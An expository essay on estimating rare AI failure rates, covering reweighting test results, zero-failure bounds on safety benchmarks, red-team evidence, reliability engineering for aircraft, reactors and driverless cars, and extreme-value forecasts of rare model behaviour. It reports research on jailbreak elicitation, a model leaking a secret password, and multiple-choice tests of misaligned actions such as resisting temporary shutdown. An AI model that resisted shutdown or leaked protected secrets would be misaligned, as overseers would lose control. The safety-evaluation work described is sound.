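Cartwright's *Predicting 'It Will Work for Us'* describes a class as "causally homogeneous" when every cause of the outcome has the same value for all members. The probabilistic theory of causation holds that all members then have the same chance of the outcome. Choosing a reference class therefore requires knowing what causes the failures. The company should separate cases in pounds from cases in kilograms if the unit affects the dose, but it has no reason to separate patients by surname.

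Cartwright also says that an average effect will be the same in two populations if the same causal laws apply in both and each homogeneous class makes up the same share of each population. If only the shares differ, a developer can correct for the difference by reweighting, using the same calculation as the earlier correction for pounds.

Suppose a developer tests a general-purpose assistant and finds a failure rate of 0.1% in general chat and 1% in coding. The test cases are 80% chat, but real use will be 80% coding.

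| | Share of chat (fails 0.1% of the time) | Share of coding (fails 1% of the time) | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 80% | 20% | 0.28% |
| Deployment | 20% | 80% | 0.82% |

To get the overall failure rate, the developer multiplies the rate for each kind of use by its share and adds the results. For deployment, that is 0.2 × 0.1% + 0.8 × 1% = 0.82%. A million uses would then produce about 8,200 failures, rather than the 2,800 expected from the unadjusted test result, even though the assistant is no worse at either task.

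Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. In a test of 10,000 cases, only 2,000 would be coding cases, and the deployment estimate depends mostly on those. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.18 percentage points, compared with 0.05 for the original test mix.

### When reweighting works

The calculation assumes that the failure rate within each kind of use stays fixed. If real customers give the assistant longer coding tasks than the testers did, and it fails on 3% of them, the overall rate will be 2.42%. OpenAI measured the effect of changing user traffic in its simulated deployment of GPT-5.4.

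The test must also include every kind of use that will occur. If customers ask for legal advice and the test included no such requests, the developer has no failure rate for them to reweight. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026) lists this requirement, known as positivity, among the assumptions behind such adjustments. Another is exchangeability, which roughly means that no other relevant differences between the two populations remain after the adjustment.

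Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when causal knowledge justifies carrying a result over from one population to another, in work that includes *External Validity* (2015). The investigator draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, then marks each variable whose causes might work differently in the two populations. Leaving a variable unmarked assumes that the mechanism behind it is the same in both, as *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) explains.

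Reweighting by a set of variables is valid if the marked differences have no further effect on the outcome once those variables are known. In the assistant example, if the only mark is on the kind of use, because the new customers do more coding, then reweighting by the kind of use is correct. But suppose the deployed assistant can also search the web, which changes how it produces its answers. The failure variable then also needs a mark, and adjusting the shares of chat and coding won't remove that difference.

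*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives similar examples, including one with two populations that differ only in age. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure for determining from any such diagram whether an experimental result will carry over, and provides the formula if it will. However, the procedure can't check whether the investigator put the marks in the right places.

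Knowing why a failure happens makes it easier to predict how often it will happen under new conditions. Suppose, as before, that the misprinted leaflet appears in 1% of conversations and misleads the chatbot in a fifth of those. The medicine company now plans to enter a country where patients ask about that medicine five times as often, so the leaflet would appear in 5% of conversations. If the chatbot uses the leaflet in the same way there, the misprint will cause wrong doses in 5% × 1/5 = 1% of conversations. The company can predict this before anyone in that country has used the chatbot, although the figure leaves out failures with other causes.

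### The extrapolator's circle

But how does the company know that the chatbot will use the leaflet the same way in the new country? It could check many doses there, but then it would have measured the failure rate directly and would no longer need its old tests. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. To know that the test resembles the target, one must apparently already know what the test was supposed to reveal about the target.

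One response to this problem is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that the less people know about the population studied and the one they are extrapolating to, the fewer differences they will be aware of, and the more justified the extrapolation will seem. Developers should be especially wary of this with a new kind of model.

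Steel replies that partial knowledge of the target can be enough. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, which causes liver cancer in rats but was not found to do so in mice. Researchers could not ethically feed people the poison to find out which animal was the better guide to humans, so they compared the steps by which each species processes it. Mice were very good at making it harmless at a late stage, but rats and humans were not, so the rat was the better model.

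Steel calls this comparative process tracing. Investigators compare the two mechanisms where they are most likely to differ, preferably at a late step through which the whole effect must pass. If the poison's effect reaches that step in humans as it does in rats, any earlier differences did not block it. *Models and mechanisms* presents the method as a way to judge an animal model with only limited information about humans.

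In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, Khosrowi (2019) thinks Steel chose a favourable case. Many people had already eaten food containing aflatoxin, and some had developed liver cancer, so researchers were trying to explain an effect they could observe. Policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something new. For example, free bed nets may reduce malaria in one region, but people in another may use them for fishing. If nobody has handed out nets in the second region, policymakers have no data on how people there would use them. Khosrowi suggests asking them beforehand, although their answers may be unreliable.

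Software developers have an advantage because the same model can run in the test and in deployment. The company could collect questions from the new country, run only the document search, and count how often it returns the misprinted leaflet, without checking any doses. But this would miss differences later in the process, which is why Steel prefers to compare late steps. For example, the chatbot might follow the leaflet more often when the question is in another language.

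### Cartwright's doubts

Cartwright doubts that investigators can usually establish the similarity they need. In *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness* (2011), she argues that a randomised controlled trial shows only that a treatment works somewhere. Researchers run such trials because they do not know all the other factors that affect the outcome, so they can't easily judge whether another population is similar in those factors. She makes an exception for a study population known to be a representative sample of the target, but says such cases are rare.

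Her example of what can go wrong is a school reform. Trials in Tennessee showed that smaller classes improved children's reading. California then cut its class sizes almost in half and saw little improvement. The widely accepted explanation is that the state suddenly needed twice as many teachers and classrooms, and the quality of both fell. Smaller classes may still have helped, but the way California introduced them also had effects that worked against the benefit.

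Cartwright thinks it is better to look for what she calls stable tendencies. A magnet attracts a pin in any location, even if something else holds the pin down. Someone who knows a tendency can predict which way it will push the outcome in a new place without assuming that the place is otherwise similar. But statistics from one study cannot establish a tendency. We must also understand why the cause has its effect, and there is no agreed method for showing that an explanation of this is correct.

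She has a related objection to Pearl's models, which assume that an investigator can change one cause without changing the laws governing the others. In practice, the change may alter those laws. For example, patients who get a reliable chatbot may stop calling their pharmacist, and the chatbot will then receive the difficult questions pharmacists used to answer. A diagram based on how patients behaved before the release would not include this effect.

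She recommends building a new causal model for each prediction. The model should include all the important causes that will be present after the change and show their combined effect. She admits that people can seldom do this reliably. To predict how the chatbot will perform in a new country, the company would have to consider the local leaflets and units, the languages patients write in, and the questions they will stop asking a pharmacist.

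## A benchmark with no failures: what failure-free testing can show

A test with no failures is consistent with a wide range of failure rates, even if nothing changes after release. Suppose a model refuses every request in a benchmark of 520 that it should refuse, the same size as the widely used public set AdvBench. The best single estimate of its failure rate is 0%, but 520 prompts can't prove that it never fails. A clean result therefore needs a different calculation, because the standard error formula used for the chatbot would give zero, and so a 95% interval from 0% to 0%.

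### The rule of three

If a model fails on a share p of prompts, and the test prompts are independent random draws, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a true failure rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 would happen only about 0.5% of the time. At 0.1% it would happen 59% of the time, so the clean run is no reason to rule that rate out. The usual cut-off is 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound on the failure rate:

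p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 prompts the bound is 0.574%, which still allows about 5,700 failures in a million uses.

The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Here that is 3/520, or 0.577%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand recommended it to doctors in 1983, for studies in which no patient suffers the side effect in question. The bound falls slowly as n grows. To get it down to one failure in 10,000 uses, a developer needs about 30,000 prompts without a failure, and for one in a million, about 3 million.

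The bound means that a model with a true failure rate above 0.57% would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of passing. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.57%. The bound also puts all of the 5% on one side, whereas the two-sided method behind the earlier interval for the chatbot's wrong doses would give an upper limit of 0.71%.

Scoring errors raise the bound. If an automated grader misses half of the harmful answers, 520 clean scores are compatible with a true rate as high as about 1.15%.

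The million uses must also resemble the benchmark. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The benchmark prompts may still be close to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against. Without some assumption about how the benchmark prompts relate to those in deployment, a benchmark with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment.

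### How far a clean result should shift the odds

Developers often want to know which of two failure rates is the true one. For example, a company may say that an update has halved the rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. Kaur weighs the evidence with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one. A run of 520 tests with no failures has a probability of 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59.4%, at the higher rate and 0.9995⁵²⁰, or 77.1%, at the lower. The ratio is 0.594/0.771 = 0.77. Someone who began by giving each rate a 50% probability should now give the higher one about 44%.

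One failure in the 520 would have a likelihood ratio of 1.54, which would raise that probability to about 61%. So in this comparison a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean run. The order depends on how common failures are:

| Rates compared | Likelihood ratio of a clean run | Likelihood ratio of one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
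| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

A likelihood ratio of 1 is no evidence, and ratios further from 1 in either direction are stronger evidence. When failures are very rare, a run with no failures is expected at either failure rate, so it is weak evidence for choosing between them. A single failure is stronger evidence because it is nearly twice as likely at the higher rate.

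A clean run and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the higher of the two failure rates is about 0.133%. Below that rate, the single failure is stronger evidence. The threshold comes from Kaur's formula, which reduces to ln 2/n, or 0.693/520, when the lower rate is half the higher.

Kaur correctly calculates that the clean run is the stronger evidence above the crossing point, but the comparison can mislead. Once the higher rate passes about 0.27%, a single failure also favours the *lower* rate, as the first two rows of the table show. For example, a model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so one failure is evidence for the lower rate, and a clean run is stronger evidence for it.

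The shift in odds a developer needs depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose an unsafe release would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two failure rates start out equally likely. The evidence then has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 9,204 clean prompts when the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, and 92,097 when both rates are a tenth as high.

Kaur concludes that benchmarks are useful for common failures and that developers should rely on other evidence for very rare ones. Suppose nobody can run more than 100,000 prompts, and we are comparing two possible failure rates, one half the other. If the higher rate is below about 14 in a million, a test with no failures will less than double the odds in favour of the lower rate. One alternative is to measure how likely each prompt is to produce the bad behaviour instead of scoring it pass or fail,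 as Anthropic did in its 2025 forecasts of rare model behaviour.

Most of this mathematics is standard, as Kaur says. The exact bound dates from 1934, likelihood ratios are textbook material, and the crossing point takes only a few lines of algebra. Kaur's contribution is to apply it to safety benchmarks, including a check of eight evaluation suites. The largest has 2,100 prompts, and a run with no failures would still leave an upper bound of 0.14% on the failure rate.

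### Why a high attack success rate can be worthless

The same calculation works for red-teaming. Suppose a red-teaming campaign has a 90% chance of getting a harmful answer from an unsafe model and a 10% chance of getting one from an acceptably safe model. If the campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. A benchmark comparing failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to reach the same ratio.

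Suppose another campaign also succeeds against 90% of unsafe models, but against 85% of safe ones, perhaps because its attacks are strong enough to get something objectionable from almost any model. If it finds nothing, the ratio is only 0.10/0.15, or two thirds. Five such campaigns that all found nothing would together give a ratio of 0.13, which is weaker evidence than the single campaign above. If the two success rates were equal, finding nothing would be no evidence either way.

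Kaur therefore argues that a red team should be judged by how much its results differ between safe and unsafe models, not by its success rate. The percentages here are invented. Real ones are hard to get because the red team would have to attack one model already known to be unsafe and another known to be safe, and the safe one is harder to find.

Testers can also easily overcount independent tests. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and adjusts each one based on the last reply, they have run only one campaign.

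### When the prompts are variants of each other

Benchmarks often contain many versions of a small number of templates. If the 520 prompts consist of 26 templates with 20 variants each, they provide less evidence than 520 unrelated prompts would, as with the reworded patient stories.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between the results on two variants of the same template. If ρ is 0, the variants count as independent tests, and if it is 1, they always pass or fail together. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 10.5. Dividing 520 by 10.5 gives an effective sample size of about 50, which raises the bound to about 6%, ten times the original figure.

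Kaur warns against that last step, because the design effect measures how much clustering increases the variance of an estimate, while the bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures at all. A better method is the beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate and lets the rates vary enough to produce the stated correlation. With ρ = 0.5, the bound is about 3.2%, which is lower than 6% because a template that the model handles badly has twenty chances to produce a failure. The 520 prompts give the same bound as about 93 independent ones. But 3.2% still allows 32,000 failures in a million uses, compared with 5,700 if the prompts are independent.

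A run with no failures can't be used to estimate the correlation ρ, because the results don't vary when every prompt passes. A developer would have to take ρ from a model that did fail on the same prompts, or assume a high value to be cautious.

Repeated answers to the same prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card didn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is what a user would experience.

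### Aircraft, reactors and the next failure-free period

Engineers faced these limits earlier with software whose failure could kill people. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Engineers would wait an average of over a million years to see a failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

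Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers had removed six bugs from a program, lowering its failure probability from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input. They found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard. Finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years, because the bugs remaining by then would cause failures so rarely.

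Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program and found that two or more failed together far more often than independence would predict.

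A test of feasible length also cannot establish that two versions of a program fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's scenarios, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. That is about a thousand times as often as independence implies, but a century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. An AI developer who multiplies a model's failure rate by the miss rate of a safety filter also assumes independence. If the harmful answers the model produces are also the ones the filter is likely to miss, the product will be too low.

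Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program that has never failed will keep working. They considered an observer who knows nothing about the program's failure rate and so treats all rates as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should assign a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to another t hours without one. This probability is one half when t equals t₀, so for this observer, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing.

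For a benchmark, the equivalent formula gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m prompts will all be clean after n clean ones. After 520 clean prompts, the chance that the next 520 will all be clean is almost exactly one half, and the chance that the next million uses will all be clean is about 1 in 1,900.

Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that nobody is that ignorant, so they also considered an observer with real prior beliefs. In their example, for the observer to conclude after 1,000 failure-free hours that the program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, they must have put that chance at about 46% before the test, so the test raises it by only about four percentage points.

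Their practical advice was to design systems so that safety doesn't depend on nearly perfect software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry, for example, prohibited assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. Requirements nevertheless became stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reported that the protection system of the Sizewell B reactor had needed a failure probability of one in 10 million, while that of the EPR, a newer reactor design proposed for Britain, required one in a billion. By then, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, but the doubt then shifted to whether the test equipment was reliable and whether the program that judged the results could detect a failure.

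### How many miles must a driverless car drive?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure bound to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, by the rule of three (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

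That is the most favourable case. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a company would need to observe about 96 deaths, because the relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) called the 400 years silly because a company could use more cars. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. This is true, but a company with 100,000 driverless cars on public roads has already deployed them. Jones was replying to Strigini, who had granted that the calculation assumes the car and the roads don't change, which is normally wrong. Strigini still thought the calculation useful for exposing claims that would fail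 even if those assumptions held.

By the end of June 2026, the taxi company Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly the required distance. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026), the national rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the required distance is 272 million miles without a death. However, Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it can't show whether the company has met this standard. A single death would raise the required distance to about 430 million miles.

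The evidence is much stronger for the combined category of crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo reports 55 fewer of these than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of about 58. Seeing only three would be unlikely if the true average were more than nine. A few hundred million miles provide plenty of evidence about an event that human drivers would have caused dozens of times, but barely enough if they would have been expected to cause only three.

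The comparison group also matters, because crash rates vary greatly from place to place. Waymo therefore advises against using the national average and adjusts its figures to the areas where its cars drive. Analysts object that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the record is little evidence of how they would perform on country roads in snow. Most of the record also comes from carrying passengers after release, so it doesn't refute Kalra and Paddock, who asked what a company could demonstrate before release.

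### Starting with some confidence

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference to take into account the reasons for thinking a driverless car is safe before it is tested on the road. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor must give a probability for every possible failure rate before the test. Few people can justify that much detail, and when failures are rare, the details they invent can determine the answer. The conservative method requires much less, such as "I am 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver". It then calculates the answer from the least favourable set of prior probabilities consistent with that statement.

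With no deaths in testing, the least favourable assumption is that a car which misses its target is only just worse than a human driver, because that is the hardest failure to detect. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the car meets its target and wants 95% must raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, a factor of about 2.1. This takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence must multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

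The same method applies to the benchmark. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that the model fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to be sure that it fails less than once in 1,000. After 520 prompts without a failure, the developer's confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 should be at least 94%. If the developer's initial confidence were 10% instead of 90%, the method would guarantee only 16%. Two people who start with different levels of confidence can therefore reasonably disagree about releasing the model, even with the same benchmark results.

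The method shows how much of the conclusion depends on the initial confidence, but someone still has to justify that confidence. Zhao and colleagues note that engineers can't prove a machine-learning system's design correct. They suggest relying partly on simpler safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. Even then, no amount of testing can support a claim that the failure rate is lower than the original target, because the assessor's initial statement doesn't cover lower rates.

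Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger. They found that if the log records that the monitor failed but not how, an assessor who tries to use the data conservatively may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

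### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

A developer who records each failure's type can also estimate how much the test has missed. Alan Turing devised the method, called the Good–Turing estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a random sample of n observations contains N₁ types that appear exactly once, the probability that the next observation will be of a new type is about N₁/n.

We can see why by removing one observation from the sample and checking whether its type appears among the rest. The type will be missing only if that observation was its sole example. If we do this for each of the n observations in turn, we find a "new" type N₁ times.

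Suppose the medicine company draws 10,000 real conversations at random and finds 40 failures. Twenty-two are unit errors, nine confuse medicines with similar names, and four overlook an allergy. The other five are each of a different kind, so N₁ is 5, and the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind of failure is about 5/10,000, or 0.05%. In the next million conversations, the company should expect about 500 failures of kinds that never appeared in its sample and about 3,500 of kinds that did. The estimate of 500 is rough because it depends on only five conversations. The company also can't tell from it how many new kinds there will be, or how harmful they are.

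The estimate depends on how the company sorts its failures. If it sorted the same 40 failures by the medicine involved, and 30 medicines came up once each, the estimate would rise from 0.05% to 0.3%. Sorting by cause would be more useful for planning repairs, but the company would have to diagnose the failures first. The conversations must also be a random sample. A red team's collection of failures would not work, because the team looks for new kinds of failure and will find more one-off failures than ordinary use would produce.

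For the clean benchmark, N₁ is zero, so the estimate is also zero, which is no more believable than a failure rate of exactly zero. The rule of three is more useful here. Since no failure of any type has appeared, its 0.57% bound applies to the combined rate of all unseen failure types.

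## Anthropic's 2025 forecasts of rare model behaviour

A failure that happens once in a million uses will almost certainly not appear in a test of 1,000 prompts. But *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, which would mean about 2,500 such failures a day. Ruling out a failure rate that high by counting would take about 3 million prompts without a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast such failures from much smaller tests. The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, measured how close each prompt came to causing a failure.

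### Prompts that have never failed

The elicitation probability of a prompt is the chance that the model shows the bad behaviour when it answers the prompt once. Suppose this chance is 1 in 5,000 for one prompt and 1 in 5 million for another. A tester who runs each prompt once will almost certainly record two passes, although the model is a thousand times more likely to fail on the first prompt.

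Many prompts that look safe when tested once can still produce harmful answers when sampled many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. With randomness turned off, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers turned it on and sampled 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

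Researchers can calculate how likely a model is to give a particular harmful answer without sampling thousands of answers, which is slow. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the harmful answer gives the probability of the whole answer. If the answer has three tokens with probabilities of 1%, 10% and 50%, the model will give it 0.05% of the time.

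The shortcut misses any answer that gives the same information in different words. Jones and colleagues still used it for most of their experiments, and checked the method on a smaller scale by sampling.

### Extending the line

Their method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher score means a higher risk. They take the ten highest scores in the test and estimate, for each one, the share S of all prompts that would score higher. They then fit a straight line to the ten points:

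log S = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach the higher scores. To make a forecast for n prompts, we need the score Q that one prompt in n exceeds. At that score S is 1/n, and the logarithm of 1/n is −log n, so:

−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b)/a

Converting the score back gives the forecast probability, p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

The formula printed by Jones and colleagues has −b where this one has +b, but the −b doesn't follow from the step before it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, print the correct version. To see how much the sign matters, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For 100,000 prompts, the correct formula forecasts that the highest elicitation probability will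 be about 1.7%, while the version with −b gives 99.6%. The −b is presumably a misprint, since forecasts made with the wrong sign could not have been as accurate as those Jones and colleagues reported.

In this example, the correct forecast rises from 0.2% for 10,000 prompts to 1.7% for 100,000 and 6.5% for a million.

The expectation of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. One of them, the Gumbel, has a tail that is nearly straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues give only an informal argument for choosing the Gumbel, so the case for the line depends mostly on how well it predicts.

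### Three measures of risk

The forecasts cover three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts in deployment. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers every prompt once.

These can differ greatly. Imagine two chatbots that each receive 10,000 prompts. The first fails 90% of the time on one dangerous prompt and never on the others. The second has a 0.03% chance of failing on each prompt.

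| | One dangerous prompt | Small risk on every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 90% | 0.03% |
| Behaviour frequency (threshold 50%) | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Aggregate risk | 90% | 95% |
| Expected failure rate | 0.009% | 0.03% |

The second chatbot is more likely than the first to fail at least once and should fail about three times as often, even though a tester would not call any of its prompts dangerous. The failure rate is the average of all the elicitation probabilities, which is different from all three measures.

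All three forecasts use the same line. The forecaster reads the worst-query forecast directly from it. For behaviour frequency, the forecaster finds where the line reaches the threshold. In the earlier example, it reaches 10% at about one prompt in 2.6 million. For aggregate risk, the forecaster draws many elicitation probabilities at random, taking ordinary ones from the test and extreme ones from the line, and calculates the chance that at least one prompt produces the behaviour.

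### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main experiments tested whether people could get a model to give dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological subjects. For each subject, another AI model wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers split these into small test sets, mostly of 100 to 1,000 prompts, and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 to simulate deployments. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024, and the base model behind each.

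They compared the line with a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores, so typical prompts determine its forecast for extreme ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell-curve baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
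| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A developer who makes a single forecast can't tell which group it belongs to. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to be made.

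The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The line's average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test prompts to a factor of about 22 with 1,000.

The sampling check used Claude 3.5 Haiku and simulated deployments of up to 10,000 prompts. It counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key word, which is a crude sign that the answer would be useful to an attacker. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. When no test prompt had more than a 50% chance of eliciting a harmful answer but a deployment prompt did, the forecast correctly exceeded 50% three-quarters of the time, which is the warning a developer would want.

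A second set of experiments involved ordinary use rather than attacks. The researchers generated about 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in areas such as sales and medicine. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action, such as resisting a temporary shutdown. On individual questions, the line's worst-query forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline's. When the researchers combined the results of ten questions, the line did slightly worse than the baseline, with an average error of 7 points against 6. A model's choice in a multiple-choice question may differ from what it does in a real task.

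### When the line is too low

The forecast assumes that the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They did in these experiments, because the same AI model wrote all the prompts and the researchers split them at random. Real attackers, however, change their prompts after seeing what fails, and customers find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues leave both problems to later work, though they hope that past conversations will often be a good enough guide. OpenAI cautions that WildChat, a public collection of past chats, may be missing sensitive uses because people shared their conversations voluntarily, and that the way people use AI has changed since then.

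The tail must also stay straight well beyond the highest test score. The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, but a deployment of a billion prompts is a million times larger than a test of 1,000.

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into three parts. The first is chance variation in the ten highest scores, which tends to make the forecast too high. The second is curvature in the tail, which can make it too high or too low. The third makes the forecast too low, and arises when the test lacks a rare, risky kind of prompt that occurs in deployment.

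Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, but a deployment of 90,000 will contain about nine. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores provide no information about the trick, even though both sets of prompts come from the same distribution. This is another instance of Goodman's problem, where the condition that held throughout the test is the absence of the trick.

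It also seems to matter in practice. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models on WildChat prompts marked as toxic and scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models.

The researchers' solution is to train the model until the forecasts are accurate. They tried this with a model that had to keep a password secret from users. At first the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. They then blocked changes that would improve the forecast by raising a prompt's risk. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the risky prompts in training were of the same kinds as those in the final test. Developers also can't train a model on tricks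 they haven't thought of.

### Sampling where failures are common

Another approach, importance sampling, makes failures common enough to count and then corrects for their increased frequency. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

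For example, suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 10 in the altered one. Its weight is 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the original model would probably contain no failures. In the experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

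It also provides a practical way to estimate the chance of any harmful answer, rather than one chosen in advance, which Jones and colleagues lacked. Angell and colleagues used their estimates to accurately forecast the worst risk among unseen prompts. However, the prompts were 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, divided at random, so the test and deployment sets would mostly have contained the same requests in different words.

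The altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that reweighting worked well for short pieces of code that could fail in only one way. Its estimates were sometimes far off for longer pieces with several kinds of failure, because the altered model didn't always reproduce them all. Extrapolating from a less altered version was safer in those cases. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures could be dangerous, even in a test.

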